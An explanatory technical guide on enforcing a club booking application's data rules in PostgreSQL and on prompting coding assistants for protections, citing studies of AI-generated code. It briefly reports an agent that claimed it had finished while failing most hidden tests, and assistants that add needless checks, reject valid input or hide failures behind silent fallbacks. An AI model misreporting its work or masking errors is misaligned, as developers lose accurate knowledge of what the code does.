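The two requests need something to collide on. Neither can lock the other's booking, which doesn't exist yet, but both concern member 12. Each transaction can therefore start by locking that member's row:

```sql
SELECT id FROM members WHERE id = 12 FOR UPDATE;
```

Request A gets the lock, counts four bookings, inserts the fifth and commits. Request B waits at its first statement until A has finished. Its count then runs as a new query, finds five, and the API rejects the request.

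The lock causes very little delay here because only requests by the same member wait for each other. The delay becomes a problem if a transaction stays open for a long time, so the API should not hold the lock while it calls another service or waits for the member to confirm something.

Locks can also cause a deadlock. Suppose the club adds a feature for handing a booking to another member. One transaction locks member 5 and then tries to lock member 12, while another has locked member 12 and tries to lock member 5. Neither can continue. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, the database detects this and aborts one of the transactions. The best way to prevent deadlocks is to lock rows in a consistent order, such as lowest member number first.

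Other mistakes leave the limit open to violation with no error at all:

- The API counts in one transaction and inserts in another. PostgreSQL releases the lock when the first transaction ends, so a second request can slip in between.
- A new endpoint or a maintenance script inserts a booking without counting. The lock does not make other code follow the rule.
- The transactions run at Repeatable Read. Request B's view of the data then dates from the start of its first query, which is the locking query itself. B waits for A, gets the lock and still counts four.

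The last of these surprises people because the code looks careful. PostgreSQL's *Data Consistency Checks at the Application Level* explains that locking a row does not count as changing it. But at Repeatable Read, if A changes the member's row, even by setting a column to its existing value, B fails with an error and the application can retry.

### Moving the check into a trigger

A trigger is a function that the database runs automatically on writes to a table. It applies to every endpoint and script, so nobody has to remember the check. However, a trigger that only counts rows is as vulnerable to the race as a check in the API. CYBERTEC gives the example of a prison that must always have a guard on duty. A trigger stops a guard from leaving if nobody else is there, but if Bob and Chris leave at the same moment, neither trigger can read the other's uncommitted change, so both are allowed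 to leave.

The trigger below avoids the race at all three isolation levels by making a dummy change to the member's row before counting.

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION check_booking_limit() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
    -- makes other bookings for this member wait
    UPDATE members SET name = name WHERE id = NEW.member_id;

    IF NEW.starts_at > now() AND
       (SELECT count(*) FROM bookings
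        WHERE member_id = NEW.member_id
          AND starts_at > now()
          AND id <> NEW.id) >= 5 THEN
        RAISE EXCEPTION 'This member already has five upcoming bookings';
    END IF;
    RETURN NEW;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER booking_limit
    BEFORE INSERT OR UPDATE OF member_id, starts_at ON bookings
    FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION check_booking_limit();

GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (name) ON members TO club_api;
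```

The last line is needed because the function runs with the permissions of whoever writes the booking. The trigger also covers updates, since moving an old booking to next week or reassigning a booking to another member could break the limit without an insert. It does not need to run as time passes, because without new writes a member's number of upcoming bookings can only fall.

A trigger takes more work than a constraint. Kalumin and Deshpande point out that the developer has to think of every kind of write that could break the rule. The capacity rule, for example, would need one trigger on `bookings` and another on `rooms`. PostgreSQL also does not check existing rows when a developer creates a trigger.

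PostgreSQL also offers constraint triggers, which can wait until the end of the transaction to run. An assistant might suggest one because of the name. CYBERTEC shows that the delay shortens the time in which the race can occur but does not prevent it.

### Serializable transactions with retries

At the Serializable level, the API can count and insert without taking locks. If the two requests overlap, PostgreSQL detects that each read data the other changed, and that running them one at a time, in either order, would have given a different result. It lets one commit and aborts the other with error code 40001.

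The API then has to retry the aborted request. PostgreSQL's *Serialization Failure Handling* stresses that the retry must repeat the whole transaction, including the logic that decides what to write. The club's API therefore has to set `app.member_id` again and recount before resending the insert. On the second attempt the count is five, so the member gets the proper message. Without retry code, the member sees a server error. Anything outside the database, such as a confirmation email, should wait until the transaction has committed.

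Serializable isolation is attractive mainly because developers don't have to find the races themselves. If a transaction is correct when it runs alone, it is correct in any mixture of serializable transactions. Ports and Grittner, who built PostgreSQL's implementation, explain that the Wisconsin court system wanted it because checking every transaction against every other was not feasible. The court's database had hundreds of tables, more than 20 full-time programmers were writing new queries, and frameworks generated others automatically.

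"Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL" reports that, in 2012, Serializable isolation reduced performance by less than 7% compared with Repeatable Read on a transaction-processing benchmark and a web-application benchmark. The slowdown would not matter at a club's scale anyway, but members are more likely to notice unnecessary retries. To count bookings in a small table, PostgreSQL will probably read the whole table, and it then treats the transaction as having read every row. Two members who book at the same moment could therefore conflict even if neither is near the limit.

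The guarantee covers only transactions that run at the Serializable level, so one script that uses the default level can still add a sixth booking. A developer can make Serializable the default with the setting `default_transaction_isolation`, but any transaction can override it. Some databases do not offer the level. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a paper on Amazon's distributed database, explains that the database provides only the equivalent of Repeatable Read, partly because this aborts fewer transactions. Customers avoid write skew with techniques such as designing the schema so that two transactions that would together break a rule must write the same data. The dummy update in the trigger works the same way.

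For this club, the trigger is probably the best choice. It works with the default settings and also applies to future code. The API only has to turn the trigger's error into a message. Serializable transactions make more sense when an application has many such rules.

### Silent and explicit rejection

Kalumin and Deshpande's experiment, published in October 2026, tested whether models write such checks themselves. Its six rules were the limit of five students per adviser, four requiring identifiers, names or emails to be unique across several tables, and one requiring everyone with the same role to have the same access profile.

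Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra wrote no checks when the prompt left the rules out. When it listed all six, their 60 answers divided as follows:

| What the SQL did | Answers |
|---|---|
| Attached a condition to the write, so a violation changed nothing and raised no error | 40 |
| Checked first and raised an error | 15 |
| No check | 4 |
| Empty response | 1 |

Applied to the club's limit, the most common kind of answer looks like this:

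```sql
INSERT INTO bookings (member_id, room_id, room_capacity,
                      starts_at, ends_at, attendees, layout)
SELECT 12, 3, 20, '2026-12-12 14:00+00', '2026-12-12 15:00+00', 6, 'tables'
WHERE (SELECT count(*) FROM bookings
       WHERE member_id = 12 AND starts_at > now()) < 5;
```

If member 12 already has five upcoming bookings, this statement inserts no rows and raises no error. The API therefore has to check the row count, as it does for cancellations under row-level security.

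The explicit kind raises an error that the calling code is much less likely to miss (the insert is shortened here):

```sql
DO $$
BEGIN
    IF (SELECT count(*) FROM bookings
        WHERE member_id = 12 AND starts_at > now()) >= 5 THEN
        RAISE EXCEPTION 'Member 12 already has five upcoming bookings';
    END IF;
    INSERT INTO bookings (...) VALUES (...);
END $$;
```

Both examples still allow two simultaneous requests to exceed the limit. Locking the member's row at the start of the second example would fix that at the default isolation level.

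The models used locks inconsistently. The most extreme answer locked seven of the schema's eight tables to insert one row, which prevents the race but blocks all other writes to those tables until the transaction ends. Other answers used advisory locks, which are locks on a number that the application chooses. PostgreSQL does not make other code take these locks, so they don't block a statement that runs without taking them. Only one answer used serializable transactions.

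Listing the rules also made the SQL much longer. For one of the rules on unique identifiers, the average answer grew from 16 words to 153, so a reviewer has far more to check. Several answers included placeholder values in the SQL without any warning, and running it would have corrupted the data.

### How much the experiment shows

The lack of checks in all 60 answers is less serious than it sounds. A developer should write a bare `INSERT` when the database enforces the rules, and with the trigger in place it would be correct for the club. No model could have predicted a limit of five students per adviser. The rules on unique emails are easier to anticipate, but a programmer given a schema and a request for one fully specified insert would rarely add a check for them either.

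Kalumin and Deshpande also chose rules that most databases cannot declare, because their paper is about such rules. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the club's first five protections, which an assistant can put in the schema once and need not repeat in later statements.

The answers to the prompt that listed the rules are more worrying, because the models had all the information and still produced inconsistent code. But the prompts covered only six situations, and the researchers classified the SQL by reading it, without running competing transactions. They also did not report results for a prompt that asked for an error on violation and safety under concurrent use. A developer who knows about both problems can ask for this and might get much better SQL.

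### When agents write to the database directly

Kalumin and Deshpande use the experiment to support a broader argument that rules belong in the database. Application code used to be a reasonable place for them, because people who understood the rules wrote it, reviewed it and kept it. Agents now increasingly send SQL straight to a database, often knowing only its schema, and discard the code after one task, along with any rules in it. The database outlasts that code and is the last point at which a bad write can be stopped reliably.

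Ports and Grittner made a similar point about administrators who repair data by hand, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on AI. But agents probably make such writes more common, and they change which remedies are practical. A retry has to repeat the decision about what to write, which may mean paying for another model call. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), which tested GPT-4o agents working on shared data, recommends locking before reading when wasting a model call is worse than skipping an operation.

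Kalumin and Deshpande propose a new mechanism, the constraint index. It keeps a small in-memory record of whatever a rule depends on, such as the number of students each adviser has. Each write locks the relevant entry, checks it and updates it in the same transaction as the table. They built a prototype for PostgreSQL and measured its speed with 256 simultaneous clients. These are the results for the limit of five students:

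| Method | Transactions per second | Safe under concurrent use |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 49,200 | No |
| Trigger that counts without locking | 37,600 | No |
| Fastest version with extra tables that store the counts | 25,200 | Yes |
| Constraint index | 38,700 | Yes |

The comparison did not include explicit locks or serializable transactions, the remedies most developers would try first, so it doesn't show how much faster a constraint index would be than those.

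Developers also can't yet rely on the prototype to control agents. The researchers wrote the code for each rule by hand, and every database write has to call that code. An agent that sends an ordinary `INSERT` bypasses it, which is the problem the paper describes. The club's trigger is slower, but an ordinary `INSERT` can't bypass it.

Kalumin and Deshpande concede that middleware, a layer of software through which all writes must pass, is an alternative. The club's API could be that layer, provided that nothing else can write to `bookings`. An agent that answers questions about room use would then get a read-only database account and make bookings through the API.

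## How to ask for protections, and how much asking helps

An assistant can write request models, constraints and triggers for a developer, but it can enforce the club's limit of five bookings only if somebody mentions it. The five ways of asking below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and they differ mainly in how many of the club's eight protections the developer spells out.

| Way of asking | For the booking application | Protections it makes explicit |
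|---|---|---|
| One general sentence | "Make the application secure and validate all input." | None |
| A named standard | "Follow the OWASP Application Security Verification Standard." | 1 and 6, in general terms only |
| Rules written for the application | A list of the club's own rules | All eight |
| A rules file | A few lasting rules that the agent reads at the start of each task | 6, with most of the others left to the schema |
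| Requirements retrieved for each task | For a cancellation feature, a tool adds "check that the user owns the record" | Whichever a general catalogue covers, such as 1 and 6 |

### One general sentence

Wu and colleagues tested the simplest option by rerunning four of their six models on all 450 benchmark tasks with one extra sentence, which asked for code that worked and was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

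| Model | Working, before and after | Working and secure, before and after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 21.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 1.1 |

The sentence made code from three of the models much more secure, with almost no loss of working code. Most tasks still ended without a secure solution, and even GPT-5.6-Sol left a vulnerability in 47% of its working programs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results barely changed. Experts who had reviewed its failures in the main experiment found the largest gaps in defensive basics, including validation "in name only", so it may have had little ability to add these protections even when asked.

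Wu and colleagues conclude that current models still lack some secure-coding knowledge. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the explanation that models often have the knowledge but don't apply it until the prompt calls for it. They gave six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, short tasks in C++, Java and Python. An explicit request for secure code raised the average share of safe answers from 21.8% to 84.3%.

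That jump overstates what a reminder does in ordinary work. Some of the tasks ask for an unsafe function by name, so a model that followed instructions counted as unsafe. A small language model also judged the answers, and nobody attacked the running code. Still, one sentence can't teach a model secure coding, so much of that knowledge must already have been there. Both explanations probably hold, for different weaknesses. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the three models that responded reached about 50% on memory safety, file paths and deserialization, but stayed near the bottom on deciding which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse.

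Vero and colleagues had tried a similar reminder on BaxBench in early 2025, telling models to follow security best practices. It clearly helped the three models that reasoned at length before answering, but not GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of Claude's programs that worked fell from 53.6% to 45.5%, while the share that both worked and were secure rose only from 32.9% to 34.5%. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones seem to lose much less functionality with the same kind of instruction.

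For the club, a general request for "secure" code might prompt the assistant to check who owns a booking before cancelling it, but it does little for the data rules. A booking that ends before it starts isn't a vulnerability in the usual sense, so the request gives the assistant no particular reason to prevent one. A developer who wants to write only one sentence should at least mention server-side validation and database constraints.

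### A general standard compared with the application's own rules

Naming a standard takes hardly more effort than a reminder and points the assistant to a detailed checklist. The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), OWASP's catalogue of security requirements for applications, covers validation and access control but not rooms, capacities or how many bookings a member may hold.

In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026) at the software company EPAM Systems measured the difference on an application very like the club's. They had GPT-5.3-Codex write the FastAPI backend for a tennis-court booking service. In some runs, the agent received only user stories, a technical specification and a formal description of the API. In others, it also received the ASVS in machine-readable form or a security model specific to this application, which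 set out its users, their permissions, the likely threats and the resulting rules.

The agent never saw the 221 tests used to grade its work. With no added security requirements, the backends failed 50, 50 and 48 tests in three runs. With the ASVS, they failed 42, 43 and 42, and with the application's own model, they failed 36, 37 and 36. The table shows the most common result for each condition.

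| Category | Tests | Failures with nothing added | With the ASVS | With the application's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business logic | 43 | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Conformance to the API description | 34 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Input validation | 38 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Authorization | 30 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Administrator safety | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Schema strictness | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Transport security | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
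| Authentication | 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error handling | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Login tokens | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Five other categories | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 221 | 50 | 42 | 36 |

Eight of the 14 failures that the application's own model removed were in business logic. No general standard could include rules such as that a manager may change only the courts they manage, that nobody may demote the last administrator, or that a finished booking must not reopen. Input validation improved by the same small amount with either document, which suggests that a standard already covers the validation that isn't specific to the application.

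The totals understate the effect on protections because some failures had little to do with them. For example, a backend that correctly refuses a request can still fail a test of conformance to the API description if it returns the error in the wrong format. Without the conformance tests, failures fell from 37 to 29 with the ASVS and to 22 (about 40% fewer) with the application's own model.

The study tested one model on one application, with three runs per condition, and the same company designed the security model and the tests. The agent also started with a full specification and failed only two of 30 authorization tests without any security guidance, so the results don't show what happens when an assistant starts from a single sentence about a club. The ranking is still plausible because the application-specific document contained rules that the agent could not have found elsewhere.

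### Writing the club's rules into a request

Grynets and colleagues give an example of how specific a rule should be. "The system must prevent unauthorized access" is too vague to guide an agent. Their better version names the user, the record, the forbidden operations and the exceptions. Writing the club's rules this way means deciding whether an administrator can cancel somebody else's booking, which the original list left open.

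A request that covers all eight protections could look like this:

```text
Build these rules into the application.
Put a rule in the PostgreSQL schema if a constraint can express it.
Reject any request that breaks a rule, and say which rule it broke.
Every rule must hold when two requests arrive at the same moment.
```

1. A booking has a member, a room, a start, an end and a whole
   number of attendees, at least 1.
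2. A booking ends after it starts.
3. No two members share an email address, ignoring capitals.
4. A booking is for a room that exists. Refuse to delete a room
   that has bookings.
5. Bookings of the same room never overlap. Back-to-back bookings
   are fine.
6. Members can cancel only their own bookings. Administrators can
   cancel any booking.
7. Attendees fit within the room's capacity. Refuse to lower a
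   capacity below what an upcoming booking needs.
8. A member has at most five upcoming bookings.

If the application seems to need another rule, ask before adding it.
```

The opening lines matter as much as the list. When Kalumin and Deshpande's prompt spelled out six rules, 55 of the 60 answers contained some check, compared with none when the prompt omitted the rules. But most of those checks rejected bad writes silently, and few were safe when two requests overlapped. The third and fourth lines are meant to address these two problems. The experiment didn't include such wording, so the developer still has to check the result.

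Writing the request in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing an API's endpoints and data, may help further. Vero and colleagues compared it with ordinary prose on three models (o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). OpenAPI raised the share of working programs by 7 to 9 percentage points, and the share that were both working and secure by 3 to 5. The club's developer could ask the assistant to turn the rules into an OpenAPI description and a schema, and read both before asking for the code.

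An assistant can also help draft the list. In another experiment, Grynets and colleagues gave a language model a description of a browser-isolation system and asked it to identify the security threats and risks. They compared its answer with an existing list that the model had not seen. The model fully covered five of the 11 threats and four of the six risks, and partly covered the rest. That is good for a first draft, although the researchers judged the matches by hand and tested only one system.

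### Rules files

A request to an assistant lasts only as long as the conversation. If the developer returns a month later and asks for a way to move bookings, the agent may never see the original list. A rules file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, solves this by giving the agent standing instructions at the start of each task. The club's could be short:

```text
# Data rules

- schema.sql holds the club's rules. Never drop or loosen a
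  constraint or trigger to make a write or a test succeed.
- Any endpoint that changes or cancels a booking must check that
  the logged-in member made it or is an administrator.
- Any endpoint that accepts JSON must use a Pydantic model that
  rejects unknown fields.
- Turn database refusals into a 409 or 422 with a clear message.
```

Only the ownership rule appears here in full. The file doesn't need to repeat the rules on overlaps or duplicate emails, because the database will reject violations even if the agent has never read those rules.

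People often advise keeping such files short so that the agent doesn't overlook anything. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them running Sonnet 4.6. The file included an instruction to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. The agent never wrote this comment without the instruction, so the comment showed that the agent had followed it.

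McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction from top to bottom, added more files and included a contradictory instruction. None of these changes had a detectable effect. The experiment is fairly good evidence that length doesn't make a large difference, but it had only about a 70% chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

The task mattered more, with compliance differing by 26 points between two of the five tasks. Compliance also declined within a session. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%, so an agent that started at 90% would fall to about 79% after fifteen more functions. The actual decline was less regular, and much of it came within the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it, but it is a reason to start a new session for each feature.

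Adding a fixed comment also requires no judgement, but to follow the club's ownership rule, an agent has to recognise which endpoints the rule covers and write a correct check.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied a wider range of instructions in real projects. They collected 621 versions of rules files and 6,541 changes that agents made in 268 code repositories, and wrote scripts to check whether each change followed the relevant instructions. Agents complied more often than not, but they tended to follow an instruction either consistently or essentially never, depending on the kind of instruction and the agent.

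If a rule tends to work either nearly always or hardly ever, a developer should be able to tell which from the first few changes after adding it. The study can't show how much of the compliance the files caused, because an agent might have done the same thing without being told.

Rules files also have drawbacks. Voria and colleagues summarise an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which the files raised the cost of resolving software issues by about 20%. Agents succeeded slightly more often with developer-written files and slightly less often with files generated by a language model. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 278-word rules file changed three agents' scores on hidden tests by less than 2.5 points. A fourth agent given the same file reported that it had finished but failed most of the tests.

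Few developers seem to use these files to ask for protections. A survey of about 2,300 such files, also cited by Voria and colleagues, found security instructions in only 14.5%. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a separate collection of 7,310 rules, most of which concerned workflow and formatting.

None of these experiments measured whether a rules file leads an agent to write better validation or constraints. A rules file is probably best used to preserve existing protections, as the first line of the club's file does, and to cover the few rules the database can't enforce.

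### Requirements chosen for each task

Most of a general security standard is irrelevant to any one feature. A form for cancelling bookings doesn't need advice on file uploads. Several groups have therefore built tools that select a few requirements for each task and add them to the prompt.

The method that Xu and colleagues propose has two steps. A language model first reads the task and names the weaknesses most likely to arise, using MITRE's public catalogue. The coding model then receives the task along with those weaknesses and the catalogue's advice on avoiding them. They tested this with Gemma 4 31B, an open model, on the Python, JavaScript and Go tasks in BaxBench:

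| Prompt | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 65.9% | 33.8% |
| General request for secure code | 64.6% | 37.3% |
| Weaknesses chosen for the task | 62.0% | 42.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from choosing relevant weaknesses. On the shorter tasks, four small open models wrote safe code 91.2% of the time when the prompt listed relevant weaknesses, but only 44.2% of the time when it listed random ones from the same catalogue. With only the names and catalogue numbers of the relevant weaknesses, and no advice, the rate was still 88.0%. This supports the argument that naming the relevant weaknesses often matters more than explaining them.

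Results were best when the prompt listed three to five weaknesses, and got worse with longer lists. With 100 weaknesses listed, the share of safe code on C++ tasks dropped below 40%. This seems to conflict with McMillan, who found that the length of a rules file had no effect, but the two experiments added different material. McMillan surrounded one simple, unambiguous rule with ordinary project notes, whereas Xu and colleagues added more and more security warnings, most of which didn't apply. The models also differed, and the strongest current ones may handle long lists better.

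Finding the relevant weaknesses is hard because a description of a feature rarely mentions how it could go wrong. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* reports that searching the catalogue with the task description alone put only 47.1% of the relevant weaknesses among the top five results. That share rose to 89.1% with a rewritten catalogue and a model that first described an insecure way of doing the task, searched with that description and then ranked the results.

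The club's developer can get some of this benefit without a special tool by asking the assistant, before it writes any code, for the three to five most likely ways a feature could be misused or store bad data. For cancellations, that should bring up protection 6. Asking first helps. In tests by Xu and colleagues, small models that reviewed and repaired their own drafts reached only 54.9%.

### More secure, but less often working

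Farinha tested a larger catalogue of requirements on BaxBench. A tool selected requirements from a security manual to match each task, without access to the benchmark's tests. Farinha compared the results with those from the plain prompt and from BaxBench's third prompt, which names the weaknesses that the exploits target. Vero and colleagues call this third prompt unrealistic, since a developer can't normally know what an attacker will try, and use it to estimate the most that prompting could achieve.

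Each row covers 28 applications, written by Claude Opus 4.5 in a single call or by Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent.

| Setting | Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, FastAPI | Plain | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| | Supplied requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| | Test-matched reminder | 27 | 23 | 85% |
| Agent, FastAPI | Plain | 23 | 16 | 70% |
| | Supplied requirements | 18 | 15 | 83% |
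| | Test-matched reminder | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| Agent, Flask | Plain | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| | Supplied requirements | 19 | 16 | 84% |
| | Test-matched reminder | 18 | 15 | 83% |

A developer needs an application that both works and is secure. Despite the impressive-looking results in the last column, supplying the requirements produced only one more such application in the first setting, and one fewer and two fewer in the other two. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

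Farinha argues that much of the loss reflects unrealistic tests. In the single-call runs, six tasks that passed with the plain prompt failed with the supplied requirements. Two failed because of ordinary coding errors, and four because the application was stricter than the tests allowed. One application required passwords of at least eight characters when the test used `pass1`, and another would not start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark provided. When Farinha replaced such values in the agent runs, the supplied requirements scored higher than the plain prompt on FastAPI and matched it on Flask. Farinha built the tool, and designed this adjustment after seeing the results, so the adjusted scores are weaker evidence than the original ones, but the objection to those particular tests seems fair.

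Giving the assistant requirements clearly changed the code it wrote. With them, 25 of the 28 single-call backends limited the length of their fields, up from none. On Farinha's 59 short Python tasks, the number that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46, as judged by a language model. The number that also passed every functional test rose from 12 to 18.

A catalogue can still omit the relevant weakness. For one BaxBench application, the tool returned 41 requirements, but none covered text patterns that take extremely long to process. The application failed the test for that exploit, while the version written with the test-matched reminder, which named the weakness, passed.

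### How added guidance breaks working code

Refusing a five-character password is defensible, but some guidance leads models to reject input that they plainly should accept. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* gives the example of a function that stores a header for a web response. Without security guidance, Qwen3-Coder-30B failed to check for line breaks, which an attacker could use to add their own headers. When the prompt included a list of possible weaknesses, the model blocked line breaks but also required the language header to contain a single language. Browsers routinely send several, as in `en-US, en;q=0.9`, and four of the model's five attempts rejected such a list.

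In another case, a function had to list the files in a folder. After receiving worked examples of secure code, GPT-OSS-20B wrote code that rejected all absolute paths, although the task didn't prohibit them. Only one of its five attempts worked.

The same study compared several forms of guidance on 119 short tasks. The figures for open models are averages over four of them.

| Guidance | Open models: working | Open models: working and secure | Claude Sonnet 5.5: working | Claude Sonnet 5.5: working and secure |
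|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 51.7% | 84.7% | 81.2% |
| List of possible weaknesses | 69.5% | 61.9% | 89.6% | 86.6% |
| Explanations with vulnerable and repaired code | 60.1% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| Review by a second agent | 79.1% | 59.1% | 89.9% | 87.9% |
| Selected weaknesses, tests and repairs | 79.6% | 71.6% | 92.8% | 92.1% |

Given a list of weaknesses, the open models produced somewhat less working code, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved on both measures. Stronger models seem better at telling which warnings apply. However, Sonnet wrote fewer working programs when given examples of vulnerable and repaired code than when given no guidance, perhaps because code written for another project's problem is a poor guide to the task at hand.

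The study's own method, shown in the last row, did best for all five models. Before any code exists, a model writes one test of ordinary behaviour and one test of a likely attack. If the code fails either test, the coding model tries to repair it, and the system keeps a repair only if it fixes one problem without causing the other. The coding model's instructions also describe the weaknesses as possible concerns, not as reasons to change what the software should do.

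A developer can apply the same principle by stating what must keep working as well as what the application must refuse. The club's request already allows back-to-back bookings. It could also specify that a room for 20 can take a group of exactly 20, that a member with five upcoming bookings can cancel one and book another, and that `O'Brien` is a valid surname.

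## When assistants add too many checks

Code from an assistant can lack an essential check and still contain many unnecessary ones. Complaints about the unnecessary ones mostly describe four habits:

- catching every error, whatever its cause
- returning a plausible default value after a failure
- testing for states that cannot occur
- repeating one check in several layers of the program

A Python function that cannot finish its work raises an exception, an error that stops the current request unless some code catches it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) complained in October that training had left language models "mortally terrified of exceptions", even very unlikely ones. The most harmful result is a silent fallback, in which code catches an error and continues with an invented value.

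*Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a function that reads a number from a database and returns 0 if the query fails. The rest of the program has no way to distinguish a real 0 from a lost connection, which could be disastrous if the number is a price. A misspelt table name would also produce 0, so testers might miss the bug.

### How a failed booking can look successful

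This ending for the club's `create_booking` handler has the same fault:

```python
    try:
        booking_id = insert_booking(row)
    except Exception:
        logger.warning("Could not save the booking")
        booking_id = None
    return {"id": booking_id, "status": "Booked"}
```

Suppose member 5 has room 3 from 14:00 to 15:00, and member 12 tries to book it for 14:30. The `no_overlap` constraint correctly rejects the second booking, but the handler discards the error and returns "Booked" to member 12. This misleads the member just as SQL that silently rejects a write would, except that here the database did report the problem.

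The corrected ending catches only the two errors that a member can do something about:

```python
    try:
        booking_id = insert_booking(row)
    except psycopg.errors.ExclusionViolation:
        raise HTTPException(409, "Somebody has already booked that room")
    except psycopg.errors.RaiseException as error:
        raise HTTPException(409, error.diag.message_primary)
    return {"id": booking_id}
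```

The second `except` passes on the message from the trigger that limits members to five upcoming bookings. Any other error goes to FastAPI, which returns a 500, and the details appear in the server's log.

| What goes wrong | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| The room is taken | "Booked", but no booking exists | 409, somebody has already booked that room |
| The member has five upcoming bookings | "Booked", but no booking exists | 409, with the trigger's message |
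| The database connection drops during the insert | "Booked", but no booking exists | 500, with the cause in the log |
| The developer forgot to set `app.member_id` | Every member sees "Booked", and no booking exists | 500 the first time anyone tries to book |

In the last case, a developer who tries the page and sees "Booked" could release an application that cannot store a single booking.

### Three questions about any check

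1. **Where does the data come from?** A browser, an uploaded file or another company's API can send anything, so the program has to check it. A value that `BookingRequest` has just accepted doesn't need the same check again in the handler.
2. **Can the state occur?** The answer has to cover every route to the data, including maintenance scripts, later endpoints and simultaneous requests.
3. **Does the failure stay visible?** Somebody who can act on it, either the member or the developer, should find out.

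| Check | Source of the data | Can the state occur? | Is the failure visible? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `attendees` is at least 1, in `BookingRequest` | Browser | Yes | Yes, as a 422 | Keep |
| `ends_after_start`, in the schema | Anything that writes to the table | Yes, through a script | Yes, as an error | Keep |
| `booking.attendees` is not missing, in the handler | A model that has already checked it | No | Depends on the code | Delete |
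| Catch any insertion error and return "Booked" | Database | Yes | No | Replace |
| Show "0 upcoming bookings" if the count fails | Database | Yes | No | Show an error instead |

A needless check that raises an error wastes the time of people reading the code, but one that silently substitutes a value can corrupt data. Suppose the handler stores `booking.attendees or 1`. The default has no effect today, because the model requires a number of at least 1. If a later change makes the field optional, a group of 25 that leaves it blank will get a booking for one person. That booking fits in any room, so the capacity constraint won't reject it.

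Some defaults are correct. The club stores a missing note as empty text because both mean that the member has nothing to say to the caretaker. *AppForge* (2025), a benchmark in which models build Android apps, includes a similar case. GPT-5 treated missing search text as an empty search, one of several null checks and fallbacks that went beyond the requirements. The paper presents this code as robust, and the default seems harmless for a search box, though a similar default for a missing price would not be.

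Catching every error can also be right when the failed step is optional. If the confirmation email fails after the booking has committed, the API should log the error, keep the booking and tell the member that no email is coming. Zac's developer guide, *Claude Code error handling*, gives the similar example of a dashboard widget that can show a fallback, whereas a program that loads its configuration should stop at the first error. According to Zac, Claude picks one of these strategies if the request doesn't specify one.

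Repeating a check is useful when each copy does a different job, as with the club's checks in the browser, the API and the database. Another copy inside `insert_booking` would only add one more place to update when the rule changes.

### How common the problem is

No study cited here measures how many of an assistant's checks are unnecessary. The evidence is mainly vendors' guidance and developers' reports, although two large studies measured something related.

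In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) analysed 302,579 commits (saved sets of code changes) by five coding assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Claude. They ran static analysers on the code before and after each commit to find the problems it introduced. The most common was overly broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases. It made up 8.5% of all problems and 14.9% of those in Python. In one case, Claude Code wrote a function for ArchiveBox, a web-archiving program, that loaded a metadata file and did nothing if loading failed. The problem was fixed within hours.

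The study had no human comparison, so these figures don't show that assistants do this more than people do. An analyser also can't reliably distinguish a harmful broad catch from a reasonable one, such as the catch around the club's confirmation email. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any detected problem, so the problem is far from universal.

The second study, *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026), examined whether tests ran the code that agents added to open-source projects. The table shows the share of added lines that no test ran, followed by the total number of such lines.

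| Kind of line | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 63.1% of 9,472 | 16.1% of 671 |
| Method calls | 73.6% of 4,516 | 36.7% of 403 |
| Statements that raise an error | 82.3% of 536 | 67.5% of 80 |
| Inside blocks that catch errors | 81.0% of 1,356 | 86.0% of 43 |

Tests covered error handling less than ordinary code in both languages. The gap was modest in Python, where tests missed most lines of every kind. It was large in Java, but that result is based on only 123 error-handling lines. An untested handler may still be necessary, but nobody has confirmed that it works. The developer Simon Willison also argued, in *LLMs are mortally terrified of exceptions*, a Hacker News discussion of Karpathy's post, that such code usually ends up full of paths that have never run.

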